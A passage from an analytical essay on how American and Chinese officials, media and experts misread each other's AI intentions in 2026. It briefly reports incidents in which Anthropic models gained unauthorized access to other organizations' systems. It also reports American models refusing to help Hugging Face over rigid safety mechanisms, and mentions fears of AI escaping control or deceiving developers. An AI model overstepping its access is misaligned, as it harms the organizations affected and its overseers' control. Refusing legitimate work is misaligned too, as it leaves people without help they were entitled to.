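He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. The plan did not call for companies to stop training new models.

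Other passages were about holding China back. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling, China's remote use of foreign data centres, and *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

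These demands were part of Amodei's case for slowing down. According to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he said that democracies should slow only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. If American companies were, hypothetically, nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before Chinese companies caught up. If export controls slowed the Chinese companies, the lead would grow and the Americans would have more time for this work. This reasoning explains why Amodei called for both restraint at home and more pressure on China in the same essay. It also gave him an answer to Americans who feared that slowing down would let China win.

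### The American quarrel

Elon Musk, who heads xAI and SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. But Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. Two days later he said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

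The two camps overlapped somewhat. Trump and Johnson both accepted the need for "guardrails", Bessent's position was fairly close to the middle, and Amodei wanted to stay ahead of China too. But they wanted different rules for American companies. Amodei wanted governments to require outside evaluators and companies to agree on limits to their own progress, while Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused the slowdown's supporters of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules to protect their own businesses.

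The Trump administration and Amodei also disagreed about selling chips to China. Trump talked about beating China, but his administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips there. Amodei opposed selling China powerful chips at all.

Anthropic had also clashed with the administration before the essay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a Commerce Department order that made the company cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The department cited national security but did not define the threat. The government probably would not have needed such an order if the company had been helping it carry out an agreed plan.

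### What Chinese ministries said

A reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American national security, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Guo responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and he called for open and inclusive development. His quoted remarks did not accuse Americans of inventing the risks of AI or of staging their dispute.

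News outlets then presented his words as replies to different parts of the essay. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treated them as a reply to Amodei's warning about Chinese AI, while The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) treated them as a reply to his call for continued chip restrictions. By 16 September, *Global Times* was presenting them as a reply to the whole "slow down" narrative, which made the ministry seem to reject the American safety argument as well.

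A second official response may never have happened. Stan wrote that China's Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The article's introduction criticized the ministry for treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry used almost the same phrase on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. The ministry was replying to official American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan's source was a *Global Times* article, which may have quoted the older statement as background. If so, Western readers were misled into thinking that the ministry had overreacted to a blog post.

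### What the newspapers said

State newspapers went much further than Guo. On 13 September *Beijing Daily*, the capital's Party newspaper, published *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). It said that Amodei's proposal only looked like a call for "anti-involution", a Chinese term for curbing ruinous competition between companies. Beijing had been campaigning against such competition at home, so the article was describing an American argument about losing control of AI in terms used for Chinese price wars. The label "tech right" also obscured the American dispute, since Sacks, who fits it much better than Amodei, was attacking the proposal. Stan attributes a commentary with a very similar headline to *Global Times*, so the two newspapers may have been circulating the same text.

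A *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety. It said Amodei's real aims were to curb Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and exclude China from global AI governance. But it also warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of "loss of control" over AI, so it evidently did not think that danger was entirely made up.

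The newspaper's articles disagreed about the American debate. On 14 September Chen reported that Trump and Johnson were putting competition with China ahead of safety, while some technology leaders wanted to slow down. The article listed recent safety problems that the companies had disclosed, including four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said fear of China was increasingly shaping American AI policy, and that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". His comment assumes that some Americans did care about safety and were losing the argument.

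Two days later the newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted experts who said both positions had the same aim, to contain China and keep American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for trade studies, said Americans always assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Team B had accused the CIA of the same mirror-imaging, but thought it made Americans too trusting, whereas Zhou thought it made them too fearful.

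Xin's specialty may help explain why his reading was more precise. Several of the other commentators were experts on telecoms, trade or technology, and knew more about what an American company stood to gain than about disputes among the White House, Congress and a company like Anthropic.

### How the Chinese claims hold up

Chinese commentators were right that the essay aimed to slow Chinese AI, because Amodei said so. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he had also told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Anthropic had written in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and should "not make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive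 cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Shultz, an American journalist, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war, so the charge of Cold War thinking did not come only from China. Chinese officials would have underestimated Amodei's and Anthropic's statements about China if they had dismissed them as rhetoric attached to a safety proposal.

The editorial's claim that Amodei wanted to exclude China from global governance is much weaker. He proposed trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments and acknowledged that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told *Global Times* that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking cooperation while trying to hold China back. The two aims don't contradict each other, but the offer was unattractive to China, which would have to accept limits on its progress while the United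 States worked to increase its lead. Three weeks later, Salib (2026), an American law professor, made a similar point in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. He thought Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Chinese commentators also attributed the essay to commercial motives. It came out the day after news broke that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing research institute, said that talk of slowing down could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to growing competition from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that safety tests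 and audits would burden small companies more than large ones. Some of these arguments had American sources too. People's Daily cited the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Soviet officials had similarly drawn on Americans' distrust of their own government when they refused to believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons.

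These interests show that Anthropic could profit from the proposal, but not that it made the proposal for profit. Coxon's resignation explains the essay's timing at least as well as the share offering does. *Global Times* also cited Anthropic's contracts for computing power, including $45 billion with the data centre company Nscale and about $1.25 billion a month to Musk's SpaceX. The contracts are consistent with Amodei's proposal, because he had said that training would continue. A company that meant to stop training models would not need so much computing power. The payments to SpaceX suggest that Musk, whom *Global Times* described as a fierce rival of Amodei's, also had a business interest in Anthropic's success.

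Ma predicted that nobody would slow down, and early evidence supported him. *The Wall Street Journal* noted that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, and OpenAI had released its powerful GPT-6 Astra model earlier that month. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but delaying a profitable model would be a much larger sacrifice and a more convincing signal. Analysts in Beijing also had no way to check what Anthropic was doing, and an evaluator chosen by American companies would not necessarily reassure them. They had reason to wait for proof of a slowdown, but its absence did not show that Amodei was lying.

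None of this shows that the American dispute was unreal. Qi's experts showed that both camps wanted the United States to stay ahead, but people with the same goal can want incompatible policies. Lutnick and John Moolenaar both wanted China to depend on American chips, yet they fought over which chips to sell. In September 2026 one side wanted legally required evaluators and agreed limits on progress, and the other wanted neither. *Global Times* quoted Sacks's attack on Amodei as proof that Americans had seen through the slowdown, but the attack was better evidence that the two camps really disagreed.

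Ma's account also has trouble explaining Trump's response. If the companies were calling for a slowdown to put pressure on China, and the government shared their aim, Trump had good reason to announce an American slowdown and demand that China do the same. Instead he said publicly that America would keep going. Qi's article presented both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as evidence of containment, which leaves little that an American could say to disprove the theory. Team B treated Soviet statements in much the same way.

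*Global Times* had been describing American AI policy in these terms before Amodei wrote his essay. In July its editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) blamed a "technological Cold War mentality" for chip controls and tighter access to American models. In September the newspaper interpreted Amodei's essay the same way. As Jervis pointed out, a reading shaped by existing beliefs can still be right, and the newspaper was largely right about the essay's aims towards China.

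### Conviction, and how Chinese engineers responded

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 18 September, offers an explanation of why many Chinese readers had trouble with the debate. Zhang wrote that political analysts in Beijing follow the same posts, papers and arguments as their American counterparts, but look in them for evidence of a coordinated plot against China. They study balance sheets and opinion polls to explain why American executives and politicians act as they do. Zhang thought these methods reasonable, but said they often missed the Americans' sincere convictions and their quarrels with one another.

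Her best example is a conversation at a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer. She told a Chinese attendee, who had worked around AI for years, that Amodei believes democracy is better than authoritarian rule and that AI will bring enormous power, so he thinks democracies must lead in AI and deny China the chips to catch up. The man was baffled and asked, "It's this straightforward?"

One conversation cannot show what analysts in Beijing generally think. Zhang traces their suspicion to a conspiratorial outlook from the Mao era, a sweeping explanation for the views of many different people. Jervis's perception of centralization may be enough to explain the suspicion, and it does not depend on a Maoist past. Some Chinese readers may also have looked for a hidden motive because they found the stated one hard to believe. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical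 of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* article by Lily Kuo, says that AI doomsday warnings strike many in China as remote and distinctly Western, though China has a safety debate of its own.

Recognizing that Amodei was sincere would not have made Beijing worry less about him. An executive who sincerely believes that democracies must lead in AI will probably keep asking for export controls even when they don't benefit his company, whereas one who used the Chinese threat only to sell shares or models might drop the subject once it stopped helping sales. Chinese analysts looked mainly for commercial motives, so they may have underestimated how durable Amodei's support for export controls was.

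AI researchers in China responded with more anger. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that helps DeepSeek's models run efficiently, published a personal blog post about living with AI that surpasses people. He expected AI to match his work within six months or a year. He wrote that he kept working because he had "no choice" but to join the arms race, since other companies would build such systems anyway. He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share powerful AI with everyone, and compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

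Liu Shengyu did not think the companies were exaggerating what AI would soon do, and he accepted much of what Amodei said about its power. Like Amodei, he feared that the wrong people would control it, but he thought those people were at Anthropic. His post spread widely. Zhang found that comments under the post and on two popular Chinese websites were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Several business outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically.

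Zhang concludes that Chinese technologists, who know the American AI community better than any other group in China, are starting to see only anti-Chinese ideology in it. If she is right, they are making nearly the opposite mistake from the political analysts. They recognize that Americans like Amodei are sincere about China, but no longer believe these Americans are also sincere about safety. However, people who comment on a viral post are a poor sample of Chinese engineers, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked its author to remove it. Presenting the post as the company's view would repeat the mistake some Americans made with Eddie Wu's speech.

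### Chinese readings of the AI Action Plan

Some Chinese scholars had already read American AI policy more carefully. The Trump administration's official strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposed more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It opened by declaring a race for global dominance, so that aim was explicit. It was harder for Chinese readers to work out how Washington meant to pursue it.

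The scholar interviewed by Fudan University in August 2026 saw Washington turning from restrictions towards a contest for control of the world's AI systems. The plan partly supported this view. It proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to friendly countries, but it also proposed tighter enforcement of chip controls, so Washington was adding a new policy more than replacing the old one. Still, the scholar was describing particular instruments and how their balance was changing, so others can check the claim against licences, sales and contracts.

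The Shanghai conference participant who complained about the plan's effect on safety arguments was worried about how China would react, which makes sense only if China had not yet decided. The *Beijing Cultural Review* had at least distinguished investors' interests from those of the American state, which the *Global Times* experts failed to do in September 2026.

A careful reader of the Action Plan could have predicted the September dispute. The plan called for removing regulations that slowed American companies, and it encouraged them to release open models. An administration with that strategy was likely to reject required evaluators and agreed limits on progress, whoever proposed them.

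The scholars had some advantages over the newspaper's experts, who were commenting briefly on a four-day-old dispute. The scholars were analysing a long official document, and the one at Fudan had a year to see what Washington did with it. The *Global Times* reporter also chose which experts to interview and which of their sentences to print. An expert who thought the American camps were sincere and bitterly divided might not have fitted an article whose headline said the opposite.

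### What state media can show about leaders' beliefs

Guo's statement is the best available evidence of the Chinese government's public position, because the Foreign Ministry speaks for the state. The *Global Times* editorial has less authority, and the experts in its news articles have even less. Reprinting can obscure these differences. The article on Amodei was a *Global Times* report republished in English on the website of the Party newspaper, *People's Daily*, and a foreign reader who saw only that name could easily think it stated the Central Committee's position.

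These articles do show what the authorities let readers see. Chinese newspapers could call Amodei's essay a Cold War script, and Liu Shengyu's post was still online on 18 September, although he had cut short a remark about communism for fear of the censors. The articles also show that editors had not settled on one account of the American debate, since *Global Times* called it a real choice on one day and a false one two days later. If the leadership had issued instructions on whether Americans really disagreed, the newspaper would probably have been more consistent.

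The articles cannot show whether Xi Jinping and his advisers thought the dispute was staged. Even if they knew that Trump and Amodei disagreed, they could still have welcomed the claim that all Americans want to contain China, because it supports self-reliance at home and appeals to countries that resent American power. The two governments were also about to discuss AI at a summit, which gave Beijing a reason to discredit American proposals beforehand. Several of the harshest articles appeared in English, so their audience probably included foreigners as well as the Chinese public.

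Private assessments for the leadership would be better evidence, but they are not public. Official conduct provides a little evidence. The Commerce Ministry's statement of 9 September attacked American "technological hegemony" but also said China was willing to hold constructive and professional talks on AI with the United States. The ministry may have said this for appearances, but it left open the possibility that some Americans were worth talking to.

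## American readings of Chinese debates on AI safety and military AI

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Chen runs China's civilian intelligence service, so his essay carried far more official weight than an article in *Global Times*. One American lawyer soon took it as a sign that China had its own reasons to restrain AI, while a Washington analyst thought it showed a government worried mainly about keeping control of society.

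### Control and speed

Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) argues that Americans are debating safety against speed, or how quickly models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China, the paper argues, the main tension is between control and speed. Chinese officials worry that the spread of AI could weaken the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order, but they also want companies and the public to adopt it quickly.

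Lee wrote this for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission closed. The project wants the United States to win the technology competition with China, so it is a participant in the American debate. Its readers may welcome the idea that Chinese safety talk is mostly about Party control, because this idea makes a joint slowdown look less promising. But Lee also describes Chinese work on the dangers that worry American researchers and names the institutions involved, so others can check the argument.

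Lee puts Chen's ministry on the control side, along with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees content rules, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. The speed side includes the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which carry out the AI Plus policy, and local officials who want to build data centres and show that people are using AI. Lee admits that this division is imperfect. The industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules, and the Cyberspace Administration supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework.

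A smaller group works on what Lee calls frontier risk, the dangers of the most advanced models. The science ministry helped write trial rules for ethics reviews. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross. Lee thinks this group has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that China's new AI safety institute also faced substantial domestic challenges.

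Foreigners may miss some of the disagreement because little of it is public. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Americans therefore have weak evidence if they take the lack of protest as proof that Chinese people have no worries about AI.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, and most of its readers were presumably officials. The agency released a new version of its AI governance framework the next day, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen probably timed the essay for that event and was not answering Amodei.

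Chen listed six risks, the first of them to political security, according to a Chinese financial website's summary. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. According to Lee, Chen feared that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest.

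The second risk was cyberattack. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The third was espionage, including leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth was foreign export controls and "closed-source" systems, which he said held back other countries' technology. The fifth was to social order, from biased algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind the technology. Chen put military AI last, and cited its use in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as evidence that AI was becoming a key part of war.

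None of the six headings covers an AI system escaping its operators' control, which was Amodei's main fear. This supports Lee's argument, though Lee overstates slightly in calling the essay the clearest evidence about China's debate as a whole. One would expect an intelligence chief to stress subversion, hackers and spies, and the industry ministry might have written a very different list. Martin points out that Chen left out China's own use of AI in cyber operations.

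The order of the list may also reflect the occasion more than Chen's settled priorities. In April he had warned about military AI in a long article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, as MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported. An analyst who read only the September essay could wrongly conclude that he considered military AI the least important danger.

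China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) says Chen called for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and faster legislation. He also wanted more research on chips and software, and did not propose slowing AI development. This approach makes sense if the danger comes from foreign technology and hostile people, because better domestic AI would then make the country safer, but it makes less sense if the danger comes from the most capable models themselves.

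Brian Hengesbaugh, an American lawyer, interprets the essay more hopefully in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. He quotes Chen's call for laws covering AI research, development and use, and for punishing people who steal data or spread harmful information with AI. He reasons that a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into a government agency would be in serious trouble, so developers have a reason to be careful. He concludes that both countries have selfish reasons to make protective rules.

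His point about incentives is sensible, and the passage he quotes goes well beyond punishing crimes. It calls for stronger legal responsibilities for AI companies and for rules at every stage from research to accountability, covering algorithm security, data protection, ethics and privacy. Such rules could eventually require a company to check whether its model would deceive its own developers. But the passage does not mention such deception or AI escaping human control, so it is only weak evidence that Chen shared the fear Americans were debating that month.

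### One word for safety and security

Part of the confusion comes from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to preventing harm from the system itself, such as a model pursuing goals it was not given. "AI security" suggests protection against spies, hackers or political enemies. A translator has to choose one, and the choice can affect whether American readers see an official as someone worried about dangerous AI or someone enforcing state security.

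The context often shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be *anquan* and controllable, and objected to countries that put their own *anquan* above that of others, according to Xinhua. The first plainly means "safe" and the second "security". David Cowhig (2026) also uses both words in his translation of Chen in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, where Chen calls for a "security barrier" around AI and for its "beneficial, safe, and equitable development".

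In other cases, the text supports translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, called this the first direct reference to AI safety in such a senior document. The expert noted that the phrase appeared in a section on public security and public safety, and took it to mean protecting the public, not policing content. But when the Cyberspace Administration's magazine quoted the phrase in 2026, it included the preceding words, which call for a stronger cybersecurity system. A translator who gave more weight to those words could reasonably write "AI security". The expert also acknowledged that nobody knew what the system would look like.

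Xi's promise to keep AI under human control is also ambiguous, and Lee asks whose control Xi means. A Californian researcher may picture engineers who can correct a model, while a Chinese official may picture the Party supervising the engineers. The two ideas overlap, since both would require a model that obeys people, but they differ if the Party has full authority over a company whose model no longer follows instructions. According to the Straits Times, Beijing might respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. Amodei worried about systems capable enough to make this response fail.

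The best way to resolve such ambiguity is to look at the actions a document calls for. Whatever word the translator picks, a rule that requires companies to test whether a model can copy itself is about safety in the American sense, unlike a rule about political rumours.

### The claim that China won't slow down

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears Americans argue that America can't slow AI down unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that many of them begin by admitting they are not experts on China.

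They can cite good evidence. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that "development is paramount". Xinhua explained that Xi's call for safe and controllable AI was not meant to shackle its development. Lee reports that Trump said, before meeting Xi in September, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

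Some Americans go further and under-read Chinese leaders by assuming that they do not care about safety. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to study and prevent AI's potential risks. Around the beginning of 2026 he told it to prepare for new dangers, and the first he named was technology getting out of control. The Cyberspace Administration's September framework lists loss of control as a core risk, and Lee says it also recognizes the danger of AI helping to create biological threats.

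The strongest warning came in mid-November, when *Qiushi* wrote that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also understand its key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". Still, the article is hard to reconcile with the idea that such fears are purely Western.

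China already limits AI companies. Martin notes that public-facing AI services must pass a government security review and register before they launch, which is more than House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to require of American companies. Beijing seems to object specifically to limits that Americans design. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

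Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and the China analyst Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race and that they would do better to cooperate. If they are right, China has an interest in limits that bind both sides. Beijing might still reject them, since governments often fail to act on a shared interest. But Amodei proposed, roughly, that China slow down while America extends its lead. A refusal of those terms is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer of equal limits.

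### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Americans who want cooperation can make the opposite mistake and treat China's governance documents as proof of what its companies do. In July 2025 China announced a global action plan that promised to guide the safe development of AI. Days later, *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) warned that Western and Chinese ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. A sincere Chinese promise of safe AI may therefore not cover what an American reader has in mind.

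The technical requirements for generative AI that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 list 31 risks for companies to check. The first category is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and violations of people's rights. Even if a model passed these checks, outsiders would still know very little about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

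The framework of September 2026 covers more of the dangers Americans discuss, but it is guidance, not law. Voluntary promises are also hard to check. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, although others later joined a Chinese pledge. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Without them, foreign analysts can't tell whether the tests are thorough. Lee thinks Chinese developers worry more about political content, because a violation could jeopardize their business long before a catastrophic risk appeared.

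Safety language can serve other purposes too. The Cyberspace Administration's magazine used the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident both to show why AI needs controls and to promote Chinese technology. It wrote that American models had refused to help Hugging Face because of their rigid safety mechanisms, and that an open model from Zhipu had resolved the crisis. Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024) had similarly found, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

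The concern may still be sincere. American companies also publish safety policies that help their reputations, and outsiders had to wait for evaluators to check some of them. Chinese documents are reasonable evidence that officials recognize a risk, but much weaker evidence that anyone has reduced it.

### What Chinese defence experts write

American claims about Chinese military AI tend to stress ambition and unity. CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) called advanced Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat to American security, and said that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Five years earlier, Kania and Laskai had found in a study for the same think tank that those boundaries were hard to break down.

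Official doctrine is ambitious. Chinese officers have written for more than a decade about "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout the armed forces, and the 2019 defence white paper made it a formal aim. Lee finds little sign in public doctrine that anyone in the military favours restraint. But a military uses doctrine to announce its goals, so doubts about reaching them are unlikely to appear there.

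*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET report by Sam Bresnick, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war and collects the technical problems described in them. Chinese defence experts complained about shortages of good military data, weak sensors and communications networks, and inadequate testing. Many did not trust AI systems to work reliably in combat. The white paper alone would have given American readers the impression of a far more confident military.

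These doubts matter because an army that distrusts its AI may be slower to let it choose targets or recommend attacks. But they are not necessarily arguments for restraint, since an officer who complains that an AI system is unreliable usually wants a better one, and describing a problem can help win funding to solve it. The articles also predate DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, so some of the problems may have eased. Bresnick studied what experts published, which may differ from what commanders believe or what units have in service.

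Purchasing records help to fill that gap. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by another CSET team, examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that the Chinese military had published in 2020. It estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems, so the experts' doubts had evidently not stopped it from buying them. Together, the two studies suggest that the Chinese military is investing seriously in AI but has trouble making it work, which is less alarming than CNAS's description but no reason for complacency.

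Bresnick's method is less likely to mislead than Pipes's reading of Soviet military journals, because Bresnick looked for complaints that contradicted official optimism, and a censor has little reason to plant such complaints. American analysts who treat one officer's vision of automated war as Chinese doctrine would be repeating the mistake behind the "Gerasimov doctrine".

Chinese experts likewise infer American intentions from American practice, as Chen did when he cited the conflict with Iran. An American official could answer that Chinese purchases make American military AI necessary. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but according to jacquesthibs, China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

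### Hawks and bluster

The most quotable statements about Chinese military power often come from hawkish officers who appear on television or write for nationalist newspapers. Andrew Chubb, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, argued in a 2013 Jamestown Foundation article, *Propaganda, Not Policy*, that their media work fitted better with officially tolerated propaganda than with a military faction pushing civilian leaders towards a harder line, as some foreign observers believed. He thought the propaganda was meant to rouse the Chinese public and make foreign rivals more cautious.

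If Chubb is right, a hawk's prediction that AI will help China defeat the United States is poor evidence of a military plan. It still has some value as evidence, because leaders who tolerate the prediction are presumably content for foreigners to hear it. But they could want foreigners to hear it whether or not the weapons work, and a government that is behind has more reason to exaggerate. Chubb was writing about territorial disputes early in Xi's rule, so his findings may not apply to every officer who writes about AI today.

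Harsh language could still matter if it forced Chinese leaders to act on it. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this with two survey experiments in China, published in 2019 as *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*. They gave Chinese citizens different accounts of how their government had spoken and acted in territorial and maritime disputes, one hypothetical and one based on recent events, and asked whether they approved of its performance.

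Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force. Fearon thought the prospect of such disapproval could make a leader's threat credible, and the disapproval appeared in China even without competitive elections. But approval rose when the government made vague, empty threats, explained that restraint now would bring success later, or reminded citizens of past injustice by foreign powers.

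Chinese leaders can therefore gain from tough talk without having to act on it, as long as they avoid specific threats. Most statements about winning an AI race or leading in intelligent warfare are vague and name no deadline or action that the public could later hold the government to. An explicit threat from Xi to use force over a chip blockade would deserve much more attention. However, the experiments measured public approval of how the government handled territorial disputes, and Chinese citizens may care less about a broken promise on AI than about a lost island.

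## How misread intentions affect an AI race and the risk of conflict

Chinese leaders and American senators can both talk tough about AI without having to act on it. Foreign governments still have to decide how to respond, and that depends heavily on how often they think such talk would come from a country whose government preferred restraint.

### An illustrative example

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back on the most powerful AI and racing to build it. In this invented example, each country gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both would most like to hold back together, so the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate but only a hare each if they hunt alone.

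Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. If A holds back, it gets 4 when B does the same and nothing when B races, so it can expect 4p. If A races, it gets 3 when B holds back and 2 when B races, so it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back makes sense only when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least two thirds. Even odds are not enough, because A loses two points by holding back against a country that races but only one by racing against a country that would have held back.

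Now suppose A starts out 80 per cent sure that B prefers restraint, and assumes that B will act on its preference. A senior politician in B then declares that the country must win the AI race at any price. A has followed B's elections and budget fights for years. It thinks there was a 60 per cent chance of hearing such a statement even if B's government preferred restraint, and a 90 per cent chance if the government meant to race. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives A's new belief that B prefers restraint:

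(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.48 ÷ 0.66, or about 73 per cent.

A's belief that B is restrained has fallen but is still above two thirds, so A holds back. A less informed observer might ignore B's domestic politics and put the chance that a restrained country would talk like that at only 20 per cent. Its belief would fall to 0.16 ÷ 0.34, or about 47 per cent, and it would race, even though it started with the same belief as A, heard the same words and wanted the same outcome. An observer who sees B as more centralized than it is will tend to make this second calculation, because it mistakes one politician's statement for government policy.

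A's estimate doesn't have to be exact, since any figure above 45 per cent would have kept its belief above the threshold. But even a well-informed A has little room for more bad news, because a second hawkish statement, if it were independent of the first, would lower its belief to 64 per cent. Ten legislators repeating the same talking point provide little more evidence than one, so an analyst who only counts speeches will become alarmed too quickly.

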